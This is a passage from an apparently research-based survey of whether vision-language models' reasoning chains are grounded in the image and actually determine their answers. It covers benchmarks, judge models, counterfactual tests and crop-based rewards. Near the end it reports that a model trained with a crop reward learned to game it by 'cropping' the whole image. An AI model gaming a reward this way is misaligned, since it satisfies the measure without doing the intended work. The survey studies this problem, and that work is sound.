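An early mistake can also be harder to notice in VQA than in algebra, where a later line often conflicts with it and gives the model a reason to go back. A model that mistakes the chair for the tray sees a grain and concludes "wood" without meeting a contradiction. It has to look at the image again to catch the mistake.

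### Checking the rationale before accepting the answer

The system in *Visual Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Knowledge-Based Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) goes back to the image. It combines existing models, without training any of them, in three stages called see, think and confirm. The paper's example is a picture of a plate of food with the question "Which food item is the knife for?"

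1. See: an object detector lists what is in the picture, such as a knife, meat, beans, plates and a napkin, and a captioning model describes the whole scene.
2. Think: a language model picks the object most relevant to the question from the list. The captioning model describes that part of the picture, for instance as "some pieces of meat on the plate", and the language model gives an answer, "meat".
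3. Confirm: the language model writes a rationale, "the knife is for cutting the meat". A separate model, CLIP, scores how well this sentence matches the picture. If the score is high enough, the rationale goes into the prompt for the next round.

The system repeats the think and confirm stages until it gives the same answer twice in a row or reaches a maximum number of rounds. It generates each rationale after the answer it explains, but that rationale can influence the answer in the next round. Chen and colleagues report that the system beats earlier methods that also learn from a few examples in the prompt.

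They describe the reasoning process as having "total transparency and trustworthiness", which goes too far. In their published algorithm, a rationale that fails the CLIP check is left out of the next prompt, but the answer is kept. If that answer matches the previous one, the system stops and returns the failed rationale as its explanation. Even when the final rationale passes, the model wrote it after the final answer, so it can't have produced that answer.

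Agreement between rounds is also weak evidence. "The knife is for cutting the meat" contains the answer, and a language model that reads it before answering again will probably repeat "meat". The CLIP check doesn't show that the sentence is true, because a picture with a knife and meat will match it quite well even if the knife is for the bread. The check can reject rationales about things that aren't in the picture, such as a fish. Multimodal-CoT doesn't filter rationales this way, and DiffCoT can't because it has no image to check against.

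### Asking for the rationale first or the answer first

A prompt can specify whether a current model writes its rationale or its answer first. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this order in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*. They gave two open vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same instructions in both conditions and swapped only the order of the two output fields. They also measured consistency, or how often a model gives the same answer in both orders.

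These are the results on A-OKVQA, before any fine-tuning:

| Questions | Model | Rationale first | Answer first | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 easy | Qwen2.5-VL | 86.2% | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| 1,075 easy | LLaVA-1.5 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 82.2% |
| 70 hard | Qwen2.5-VL | 80.0% | 75.7% | 82.2% |
| 70 hard | LLaVA-1.5 | 65.7% | 75.7% | 74.3% |

On the 70 hard questions, Qwen did better by three questions when it wrote the rationale first, and LLaVA did better by seven when it wrote the answer first. Liang and colleagues interpret this as showing that the better order depends on the model, but differences this small are weak evidence.

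The order of rationale and answer had a larger effect on e-SNLI-VE, a dataset in which a model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) on contradictions was 79.2 with the rationale first and 52.1 with the answer first. Fine-tuning on explanations in both orders nearly eliminated the gap, raising the scores to 87.4 and 88.4.

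In another test, Winoground, a model has to decide which of two images fits a caption. The captions come in pairs that use the same words to describe different relations. The order of the output had a strange effect on Qwen:

| Correct image | Rationale first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| The first one shown | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| The second one shown | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% |

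Writing the rationale first barely changed Qwen's overall accuracy. It mainly shifted the position Qwen favoured from the second image to the first. Looking at only one row would therefore give the false impression that rationales help a lot or harm a lot.

Consistency is a poor measure of faithfulness, although Liang and colleagues use it as one. They argue that the order of explanation and answer should have little effect if the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. But on the same test, LLaVA chose the first image almost every time, whatever the caption, so its answers in the two orders agreed 94.6% of the time for one caption and 98.7% for the other. Its rationales had nothing to do with that pattern. Consistency will always be high when a model's steps don't affect its answers, and may well fall when they do, because steps that come first can then change the answer.

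Low consistency is also hard to interpret, because some of the disagreements are formatting failures. When the rationale came first, Qwen more often wrote answers like "None of the options provided" or added extra formatting, which the scoring software could not read.

One example shows the limits of fine-tuning. LLaVA is asked what the orange vehicles in a picture of an airport are for, and the right option is "air traffic". After fine-tuning, it chooses this option whether it writes the answer or the rationale first. When it answers first, it then explains that the vehicles are shuttles for passengers, which was one of the wrong options. When it writes the rationale first, it explains that the vehicles guide the planes, which at least supports the answer.

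### When the order on the page is not the order of computation

All these comparisons assume that a model writes text from beginning to end. Diffusion language models instead start with a whole block of blank or random tokens and improve all of it over many passes, so the end of a text can influence the beginning. In *Diffusion of Thought*, Ye and colleagues (2024) used such a model to develop several reasoning steps together on multiplication, logic and school maths problems.

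The formula for NLX-GPT split the joint probability of answer and explanation with the answer first. One can also put the explanation first:

p(a,e|I,q) = p(e|I,q) · p(a|I,q,e).

Both splits are always mathematically valid. In a model that writes from left to right, the split that matches the printed order also describes how the model produced the text. Neither split describes how a diffusion model produces text, so an answer at the top of the page may depend on the explanation below it.

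DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, gives a clear example. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, asked it how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. They then looked at the model's best guesses after each pass:

- After pass 3, it was undecided between a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and a one-digit answer.
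- By pass 4, its top guess was 9.
- Over the next three passes, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8.

The squares of 21 to 28 lie between 400 and 800, so 8 is right if 400 itself doesn't count. The answer changed after the reasoning formed, which suggests that the reasoning caused the correction. A reader who saw only the final text would take the reasoning for a post-hoc justification. A stronger test would alter the reasoning between passes and check whether the answer changed accordingly.

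Engels and colleagues also found that the model sometimes settles on a wrong answer before it finishes reasoning and then fails to change it. They suggest that it can correct itself only while it is still uncertain.

Some steps in a computation may not appear in the final text. In another experiment, the model had to continue a series in which each number depends on the earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold".

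In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this freedom helps. They hid numbers in a long passage and asked models to find them and put them into a formula. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that normally fixes the tokens it is most confident about first but can also be forced to go from left to right.

| Model | Reasoning first | Answer first |
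|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA, most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, forced to go from left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

Qwen did much worse when it couldn't reason first, while LLaDA's performance dropped far less. LLaDA completed its answers later for harder formulas. It took about 10 of 256 passes for X + Y + Z, 63 for (X + Y) × Z, and 203 for the hardest formula.

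LLaDA fixed one token per pass, so when it completed the answer to an easy sum after 10 passes, it had fixed only about ten tokens in total. Most of the written reasoning must have come afterwards, as in an ordinary model that answers first. A later answer isn't necessarily a good one either, since LLaDA solved only 1 of the 109 hardest problems.

Factors other than architecture also matter. LLaDA and Dream-7B are both diffusion models, but Dream-7B was initialized with weights from a left-to-right model. When the models had to give the answer first, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 46% in relative terms for Dream-7B and by only a few percent for LLaDA.

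DiffusionGemma can choose the order in which it generates tokens only within a block of 256. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* explains that the model finishes one block before it starts the next, so an answer in the first block can't benefit from reasoning in the third. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded which positions the model fixes at each pass, using 686 prompts, and found that the order within a block is neither purely parallel nor purely sequential.

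The intermediate passes are at least readable. DiffusionGemma passes vectors as well as tokens from one step to the next, and these vectors could in principle carry reasoning that nobody can follow. Engels and colleagues removed everything from the vectors except tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on maths, science and coding tests. More than 85% of those tokens were guesses at the final text or close to it. Still, the same researchers judge in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* that it is harder to reconstruct how this model reaches an answer than how a left-to-right model does.

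A record of the passes would show whether such a model's answer settled before or after the steps in its explanation, but not whether the answer depended on them. In VQA, the model could take longer to settle on an answer because the object is hard to see, and still get the answer directly from the image.

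## Whether the steps match the image

A step can misdescribe the image and still lead to the right answer. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to say which of two drawn solutions contains more dissolved particles. The model writes that solution A has 5 and solution B has 4, and answers A. One of these counts is wrong. If A has 6 particles, the answer is still right, but if B has 6, the answer is wrong.

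Miscounting A is harmless because it doesn't change which number is larger. Other false steps are harmless because they concern something irrelevant, such as the colour of the particles. In a yes/no question, a model that gets a step wrong still has a good chance of giving the right answer by luck. It may also have reached its answer without using the steps.

A model can also describe an image accurately but draw the wrong inference from it. Suppose solution A has 5 particles in 40 mL of water, solution B has 4 in 20 mL, and the question is which is more concentrated. A model could count the particles correctly but ignore the volumes and answer A.

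### Perception steps and reasoning steps

Uppaal and colleagues therefore divide a chain into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. The two particle counts are perception steps, and "Since A has more particles, the answer is A" is a reasoning step. Only perception steps can be true or false of the image. They call a perception step's truth "visual faithfulness", but grounding is a better name, because a step can be true of the image without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

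The judge is another vision-language model, Claude 4 Sonnet. It first describes the image in its own words, then labels each sentence as perception or reasoning, and marks each perception step as true or false of the image. The unfaithful perception rate (UPR) is

UPR = number of false perception steps / number of perception steps,

counted over a whole dataset. If one chain has 1 false step out of 2 and another has none out of 8, the UPR is 10%, although half of the chains contain an error. A model can also lower its UPR without making fewer mistakes, by adding easy observations such as "there are two beakers".

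The line between perception steps and reasoning steps is not always clear. The judge's instructions define perception steps as ones that describe or interpret visual content, and reasoning steps as ones that go beyond direct description. "The man is waiting for a bus" could be either, and if the judge calls it reasoning, nobody checks whether it is true.

To test possible judges, two of the paper's authors counted the perception steps in 300 chains and how many of those steps were false. Uppaal and colleagues then compared each judge's counts with the human counts using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. They treat values above 0.6 as acceptable.

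| Judge | Agreement on perception steps | Agreement on false steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The best judge identifies perception steps well but is only fair at finding the false ones. On the chains for ScienceQA questions, its agreement with the raters on false steps was 0.56, below the paper's threshold. Because the raters gave only a count of false steps for each chain, a judge could agree with them that a chain has one false step while marking a different sentence as false. Asking the judge to justify its labels lowered the agreement slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65.

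### Repairing only the faulty steps

Uppaal and colleagues use a similar check to correct chains as a model writes them:

1. The model writes its chain.
2. A detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first perception step that is false in a way that matters to the question.
3. The model receives the chain up to that point, with a note that the last sentence misdescribes the image, and rewrites only that sentence. It gets up to three tries.
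4. The model continues from the rewritten sentence, and the detector checks the new steps.

The method requires no training and leaves the earlier steps unchanged. Uppaal and colleagues tested it on four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in reasoning. The three benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions that mainly test perception.

| Model | Benchmark | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
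|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

The UPR fell by more than half in every case. Accuracy usually rose, but OpenVLThinker's fell by three percentage points even though its steps became much more accurate.

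Better steps may also explain less of the accuracy gains than they seem to. When Uppaal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector for ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, the UPR fell to 2.1%, almost as low as with Claude. But accuracy also fell, to 32.0%, compared with 35.0% without any repair. One possible explanation is that a good detector's feedback gives hints about the picture, and Claude's hints were better than Qwen's. If a model writes that a dog is facing left and is told that this is wrong, it can guess that the dog is facing right without looking again.

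The model also failed to fix many steps. The detector flagged 5,532 steps, of which the model fixed 2,096 on the first try and 1,219 more on the second or third. The other 2,217, or 40%, were still faulty after three tries. (According to the caption for these counts, over 90% of unfaithful steps were corrected within three tries, but the counts give 60%.) Uppaal and colleagues think the model probably lacks the visual knowledge to describe these details correctly. If so, asking it to look again won't help, and it would be better for the model to say it can't tell.

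### Spotting the difference between two pictures

A model can often describe a picture plausibly without looking at it closely, since buses are usually on roads and bananas are usually yellow. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder by asking models to compare two almost identical photographs. In one pair, a passenger at a crowded train station has a suitcase that is red in the first photograph and green in the second. The model can't work out from general knowledge which object changed, so it has to compare the pictures.

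The benchmark has 3,000 pairs of images. In each pair, software changed the colour of an object, removed it or moved it, and people checked the result. Two thousand pairs have one difference, and the rest have two to five. Models can guess the kind of change to some extent, because there are only three, but they can't easily guess which object changed.

For the pairs with one difference, Lv and colleagues asked each model whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. These are the percentages of pairs for which a model contradicted itself, for example by answering "yes" to both:

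| Model | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 14.6% | 22.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.5% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.5% | 29.7% | 12.5% |

The two smaller models at the bottom mostly missed the differences between the pictures, which makes them seem more reliable as the task gets harder. InternVL2.5-8B classified 86.5% of the easy pairs and 98.4% of the hard pairs as the same, and a model that detects no differences is unlikely to contradict itself. When uncertain, the larger models more often gave the answer the question suggested.

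Lv and colleagues describe two ways models fail. In perceptual blindness, the model attends little to the part of the picture that changed, and guesses. In perception-reasoning dissociation, it attends to the right part but describes it wrongly. In one example, a model attends to two different food items but describes them as identical.

The examples illustrate both failures but do not show how often each occurs. The distinction between the failures also depends on maps of the model's attention. A model might attend to the food and still fail to recognize it, so an apparent dissociation could be another failure of perception.

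The benchmark does show how often the two failures occur together. On pairs with several differences, Lv and colleagues asked each model to describe the differences and had GPT-4o check whether each description matched a real one. GLM-4.5V did best, with 58.3% of its descriptions correct, followed by Qwen3-VL-235B with 44.8%. GPT-4o scored 39.3%.

GLM-4.5V also scored 92.5% on a measure of how close a model's count of the differences is to the true number, and Lv and colleagues call the gap between the two scores "seeing but lying". That label is too strong, because a model can get close to the right number without identifying what has changed. Every pair in this part of the benchmark has two to five differences, so a model that always answered "three" would score at least 50%. The prompts also encouraged models to invent differences. If a model answered that there were two, the next prompt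 repeated that number as fact and asked the model to find them, even if the number was wrong or only a guess.

### Making the model use the image more

Lv and colleagues found that the share of attention that models give to the image starts low and falls further as they write. Their method, SAGE, tries to counteract this without retraining the model. It changes three things:

- It increases the attention given to the image by 10% in the early layers and reduces the attention given to the system prompt. In later layers, the size of the increase depends on how fast attention to the image is falling.
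- It scales down the feed-forward layers, which store much of the model's general knowledge, by 10% when their output diverges too far from that of the attention layers.
- It favours words that depend on the relevant part of the picture.

For the last change, the model processes the picture twice, once as it is and once with the most relevant region hidden. If L is the score it gives a possible next word with the full picture and L′ is the score with the region hidden, the new score is

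L + 0.5 · max(0, L − L′).

For example, if hiding the suitcase lowers the score for "green" from 4 to 2, SAGE raises the original score from 4 to 5. It leaves the score for a word like "the" about the same, because hiding the suitcase barely changes that score.

SAGE improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B only slightly, raising the share of correct descriptions from 29.5% to 33.7%. The first two changes together raised it to 30.9%, and most of the gain came from the last one. The model's answers to the "same" and "different" questions also became more consistent, but about two thirds of the differences it described were still wrong.

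SAGE is weak in cases of perceptual blindness because it uses the model's own attention to choose which region to hide. If the model has overlooked the suitcase, SAGE will probably hide something else. Forcing more attention onto the image doesn't solve the problem either. Increasing the attention boost from 10% to 20% lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 81.4% on a test of detecting whether objects are present in a picture.

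### Checking the relations in a chain

Relations such as "to the left of" are among the hardest for a model to report accurately, and they are easy to overlook when checking a list of objects. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) checks these relations against GQA's scene graphs. Its test set has 899 questions, nearly all yes/no, such as whether there are kittens to the right of bread that is to the right of a knife.

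A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the question, the correct answer, the scene graph, and the model's reasoning and answer. It scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 for how well it is grounded. A score of 1 means the spatial evidence supports the reasoning, 0.5 means some step has weak or missing support, and 0 means the reasoning contains invented or contradictory claims. Sousa and colleagues call a correct answer a "shortcut" if its reasoning scores 0.5 or less.

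| Model | Accuracy | Right answers scoring 0.5 or less | Right answers scoring 0.4 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3% | 58.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3% | 47.3% | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3% | 45.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9% | 39.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 26.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

Sousa and colleagues emphasize the higher figures in the last two columns, but most of the chains counted there scored exactly 0.5, which means that they left something out, not that they stated a wrong relation. In a typical case, the question is whether a teddy bear is to the right of some others hanging from the ceiling, and the model just turns the question into a statement. The statement may well be true, but it doesn't show the reasoning. The lower figures are a better estimate of how often right answers come with seriously wrong reasoning.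 By that measure, such reasoning is rare for most of these models and common for the two InternVL models.

A low score doesn't always mean the reasoning is bad. The right answer to the kitten question is "no", because there is a bird to the right of the bread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adds that there are no cats or kittens anywhere in the image, which is enough to answer the question without finding the knife. A judge that looks for every relation in the question could give this valid argument a low score.

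Across nine models, accuracy averaged 1.9 percentage points higher on questions that chain several relations than on those with one. Sousa and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with perceiving each relation than with combining them. If errors accumulated with each step, one would expect lower accuracy on the longer chains, though a yes/no answer can be correct despite many errors in the steps.

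Training on chains written from the scene graphs raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 78.9% to 85.0% and reduced its shortcut rate from 26.0% to 22.2%. However, the share of right answers scoring 0.4 or less rose from 1.8% to 2.9%. The training seems to have done more to make the model's explanations fuller than to reduce serious mistakes. A smaller model trained the same way also got worse at other spatial tests, falling from 45.3% to 38.0% on one of them.

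### Whether the scores help people

He and colleagues tested whether grounding scores help people decide when to trust an answer about a picture they can't see. For their Visual Fidelity score, GPT-4o turns the details in an explanation into yes/no questions about the image and then answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. They combined this score with Contrastiveness, which measures how well an explanation rules out the other possible answers.

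Visual Fidelity alone was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. On A-OKVQA, it was on average 0.12 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The difference was 0.26 for Contrastiveness and 0.30 for the product of the two. This makes sense because an explanation can describe a picture accurately and still omit the detail that decides the question. In the example where a model wrongly answered "noon", Visual Fidelity was 0.50 and Contrastiveness was 0.57. Their product was 0.29, a much clearer sign that the answer was wrong than either score alone.

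In the user study, participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the image. Some also saw a score. They judged whether the answer was right, or said they were unsure. On A-OKVQA, showing the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. It also reduced how often they believed a wrong answer by 15.4 points, while either score by itself reduced this by only about 2 to 4 points.

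The numbers helped participants even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. Results were almost the same when the screen labelled the same number "AI confidence". How much a score helped depended on how closely it tracked right answers. For Visual Fidelity, describing which details the check had confirmed worked somewhat better than showing a number. This is encouraging because users can also see from the description what may be wrong.

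The accuracy figures leave out "unsure" responses, so they don't show how often the scores helped people reach a decision. He and colleagues didn't specifically recruit blind people, who are among the intended users, and they say the scores need testing with them.

### When the judge is wrong

All these measures depend on a model's judgement, and checks of that judgement have given mixed results. He and colleagues had human experts examine 210 of GPT-4o's verification questions, and the experts found that it answered 95.0% of them correctly. But the questions covered 100 explanations, or only about two each, so one mistake could change an explanation's score by half.

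For SpatialChain, six people scored 198 chains, two per chain. The rank correlation between the judge and an individual person was 0.49, compared with 0.44 between two people. Sousa and colleagues take this as validating the judge. It shows that the judge agrees with a person about as well as another person does, but also that people often disagree about what counts as well-grounded reasoning. The judge gave low scores to 56 chains that people scored highly. Those chains mentioned fewer relations, which seemed reasonable to people looking at the picture but lowered the score from the judge, which worked from a scene graph.

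The choice of judge also changes the measured shortcut rates. When Sousa and colleagues used GPT-5.6 instead of Claude, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose from 26.0% to 58.8%, and InternVL3.5-4B's from 58.0% to 69.9%. The models' ranking stayed similar (rank correlation 0.88). The scores are therefore somewhat reliable for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a given model reasons badly.

Even an accurate total can hide mistakes about individual steps. If u is the true share of false steps, s the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of true steps that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

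s · u + f · (1 − u).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are false, and the judge flags 80% of the false steps and 2% of the true ones. It reports 98 false steps, close to the true count of 100, even though it missed 20 false steps and wrongly flagged 18 true ones.

This matters more once a detector chooses which steps to repair. In the invented example, the model would correct at most 80 of the false steps, and 20 would remain. A second judge with the same blind spots would also miss those 20 and report almost no errors. Uppaal and colleagues ran some risk of this, since both their detector and judge were Claude models. The similar drop in UPR with Qwen as the detector suggests that shared blind spots explain little of the improvement. But a model that gets three tries may still write a sentence that passes because it is vague, such as "she is wearing something on her head" instead of "she is wearing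 a hat".

### True steps that play no part in the answer

The main limit of all these tests, even with a perfect judge, is that they don't show whether a model uses its steps to reach its answer. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, so a chain with a UPR of zero can still be unfaithful.

Repairing steps could make an explanation less faithful. In the earlier bakery example, a model answered that the shop was open because it mistook a reflection for a lamp, and its false step showed this mistake. If a detector makes the model write "the lights are off" but the model still answers "yes", the explanation describes the picture more accurately but no longer shows the mistake that led to the answer. If the answer changes to "no", the correction has done some good.

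Comparing the steps with the image can't show whether the model used a true step or ignored it. To find out, researchers have to change the step, or an image crop within the chain, and see whether the answer changes.

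## Whether the steps determine the answer

Suppose a model writes that the tray in the earlier photograph has a visible grain, and then answers "wood". To test whether that step mattered, a researcher can change it to "the tray has a glossy surface and a moulding seam", keep the photograph and question the same, and ask for the answer again. If the model now answers "plastic", the step affected the answer. If it still answers "wood", the step may have had no influence, or the photograph may have overridden the false claim.

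An unchanged answer is informative only if the altered steps support a different one. Changing "tray" to "chair", for example, would make another step false, but the chair is also wooden, so a model that followed every step would still answer "wood".

### Cutting and corrupting a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed several versions of this test for a text-only model with 175 billion parameters. The model wrote 100 chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long, for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets. In one version, called early answering, they cut each chain after every sentence and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer without the chain as with all of it, the chain probably made no difference.

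They also had another model put a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The original chain correctly arrives at 7.2%. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

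For each test, Lanham and colleagues calculated a score that is roughly the average share of answers that changed:

| Questions | Score, chain cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

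The same model depended heavily on its steps for algebra problems and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without them. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so steps can determine an answer without making it more likely to be correct. Larger models depended less on their steps in most of the tasks, perhaps because they could answer more questions without them.

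Two further tests checked whether a chain could help for reasons other than its stated content. Replacing the chain with dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, so the benefit probably did not come from information encoded in the exact wording. These results come from one model that is now old, but most later work still builds on the tests.

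The mistake test can underestimate how much the steps matter, since a model may correct the mistake. It also can't prove that an explanation is faithful. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

### Changing the text or the image crops

Some vision-language models can zoom in on part of an image while they reason. A model asked about the colour of a distant cart might write that it needs a closer look, give the coordinates of a region, receive an enlarged crop, and then answer. Its reasoning chain therefore contains both text and images, and either could affect the answer.

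*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tests them separately in two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. To corrupt the text, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a mistake. To corrupt the picture, they replaced the crop with one from a different part of the image, overlapping little or not at all with the original. They defined two effects:

textual effect = accuracy(false text, original crops) − accuracy(original text, original crops)

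visual effect = accuracy(original text, wrong crops) − accuracy(original text, original crops)

A large negative number means that the model needed the part that was corrupted. These are the results in percentage points on V\* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs, and on two versions of HR-Bench, which has even larger images:

| Model | Effect | V\* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
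|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Textual | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| DeepEyes | Visual | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Textual | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Visual | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

All the textual effects are statistically significant, but none of the visual effects are. On V\* Bench, the visual effects amount to a difference of two questions for DeepEyes and three for Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the relevant object inside them, made just as little difference.

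However, the comparison favours the text. GPT-4o was instructed to make the false text support one of the wrong options, whereas a crop of an empty pavement only removes evidence for the right one. A fairer visual test would show the model a cart of the wrong colour.

Keeping the text fixed could also reduce the effect of swapping the image crop, because a model that has already written that the cart looks green can still answer "green" after the swap.

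### Whether the full image explains the small visual effect

The models still have access to the original photograph when they answer. A crop only magnifies part of that photograph, so a model could base its answer on the photograph even when the crop is bad. The small visual effect shows that these crops mattered little, but it doesn't show that the models fail to use visual evidence.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that the crops are often redundant. DeepEyes scored 83.3% on V\* Bench whether or not it could zoom, and 83.8% when every crop it asked for came from a random part of the image. In the random-crop test, the model wrote its later text after seeing the random crop, so the small effect can't be due to fixed text.

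To study single crops, Wang and colleagues stopped the model before and after each one and read off the probability of each answer option. They calculated

g = p(correct option) − p(most likely wrong option)

and compared how much g rose after the requested crop and after a random one. The difference between the two is the crop's own contribution. When g was already above 0.95 before the crop, they counted the model as sure of the answer.

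| Model | Rise in g, requested crop | Rise in g, random crop | Crops requested when already sure | Crop's contribution when not yet sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.41 | 0.36 | 37% | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 21% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 64% | 0.55 |

Access to the full image explains the results for Qwen3-VL-8B well. The model usually had high confidence in the right answer before it zoomed in, so the crop added little, but the crop helped a great deal when confidence was low. The explanation works less well for DeepEyes, because even when its confidence was low, the right crop helped only slightly more than a random one. Most of its gain came from zooming in anywhere, perhaps because it had been trained to answer only after a crop.

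Wrong crops can lower accuracy even when a model has access to the full image. When Wang and colleagues replaced every crop with a wrong one, accuracy on V\* Bench fell from 87.8% to 23.6% for Mini-o3 and from 91.1% to 30.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Part of the drop was an artefact, because the models often detected that the crop was wrong and requested another until they ran out of calls, which happened in 84.8% of Mini-o3's attempts. But accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers made the models answer at the limit.

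Larger models show a similar mixture. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) let four models request drawings on an image, such as a highlighted object or an extra line. In one condition, the software returned a plausible but wrong drawing. The models always had access to the original image.

| Model | All tasks, text only | All tasks, normal drawings | All tasks, wrong drawings | 3D scenes, normal drawings | 3D scenes, wrong drawings |
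|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 67.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 57.0% | 40.0% |

Wrong drawings did little harm overall but a lot in 3D scenes, where the questions ask about objects' attributes and positions. Three of the four models did better overall without any drawings. Yan and colleagues distinguish whether a picture helps a model from whether the model depends on it. Qwen3-VL-32B depended on its drawings in 3D scenes but scored 60.0% there with text alone.

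A stricter test of a crop would take the original photograph away and see whether the model could still answer.

### Rewarding crops that are enough to answer from

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* includes a similar test, but a different model answers. GPT-4o receives only the question and the crops, and the crops count as sufficient if it answers correctly. On V\* Bench, the crops were sufficient for 59.41% of DeepEyes' chains and 40.98% of Pixel-Reasoner's. The two models answered 89.0% and 87.4% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so many of their right answers probably didn't come from the crops.

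The researchers blame the training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question and learns to favour the ones that earn a higher reward. The usual rewards for zooming models depend on the final answer, the format and sometimes the use of the zoom tool, so a model loses nothing by zooming in on the wrong place. The researchers added a term for the quality of the crops:

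reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 · s · m

Here s is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The factor m, which rewards small crops, is the average amount of cropped image across the attempts at a question divided by the amount in this attempt, capped at 2.

Suppose the attempts use 400 units of cropped image on average. A sufficient crop of 200 units has m = 2 and gets a bonus of 1. A sufficient crop of 1,600 units has m = 0.25 and gets a bonus of 0.125. An insufficient crop gets no bonus, however small it is.

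Without the factor m, the model learned to collect the reward easily by "cropping" the entire image, typically twice. GPT-4o could answer only 58.11% of the V\* Bench questions from those crops. With both factors, it could answer 75.92%, which suggests that a tight crop can show details that are hard to see in the full image.

The rise from Pixel-Reasoner's 40.98% to 75.92% is large, and human annotators found a similar rise, from 43.72% to 71.73%. But it mostly shows that training improved what the reward measures. The reward depends on whether another model could answer from the crop, so a model could learn to produce good crops and still answer from the full image.

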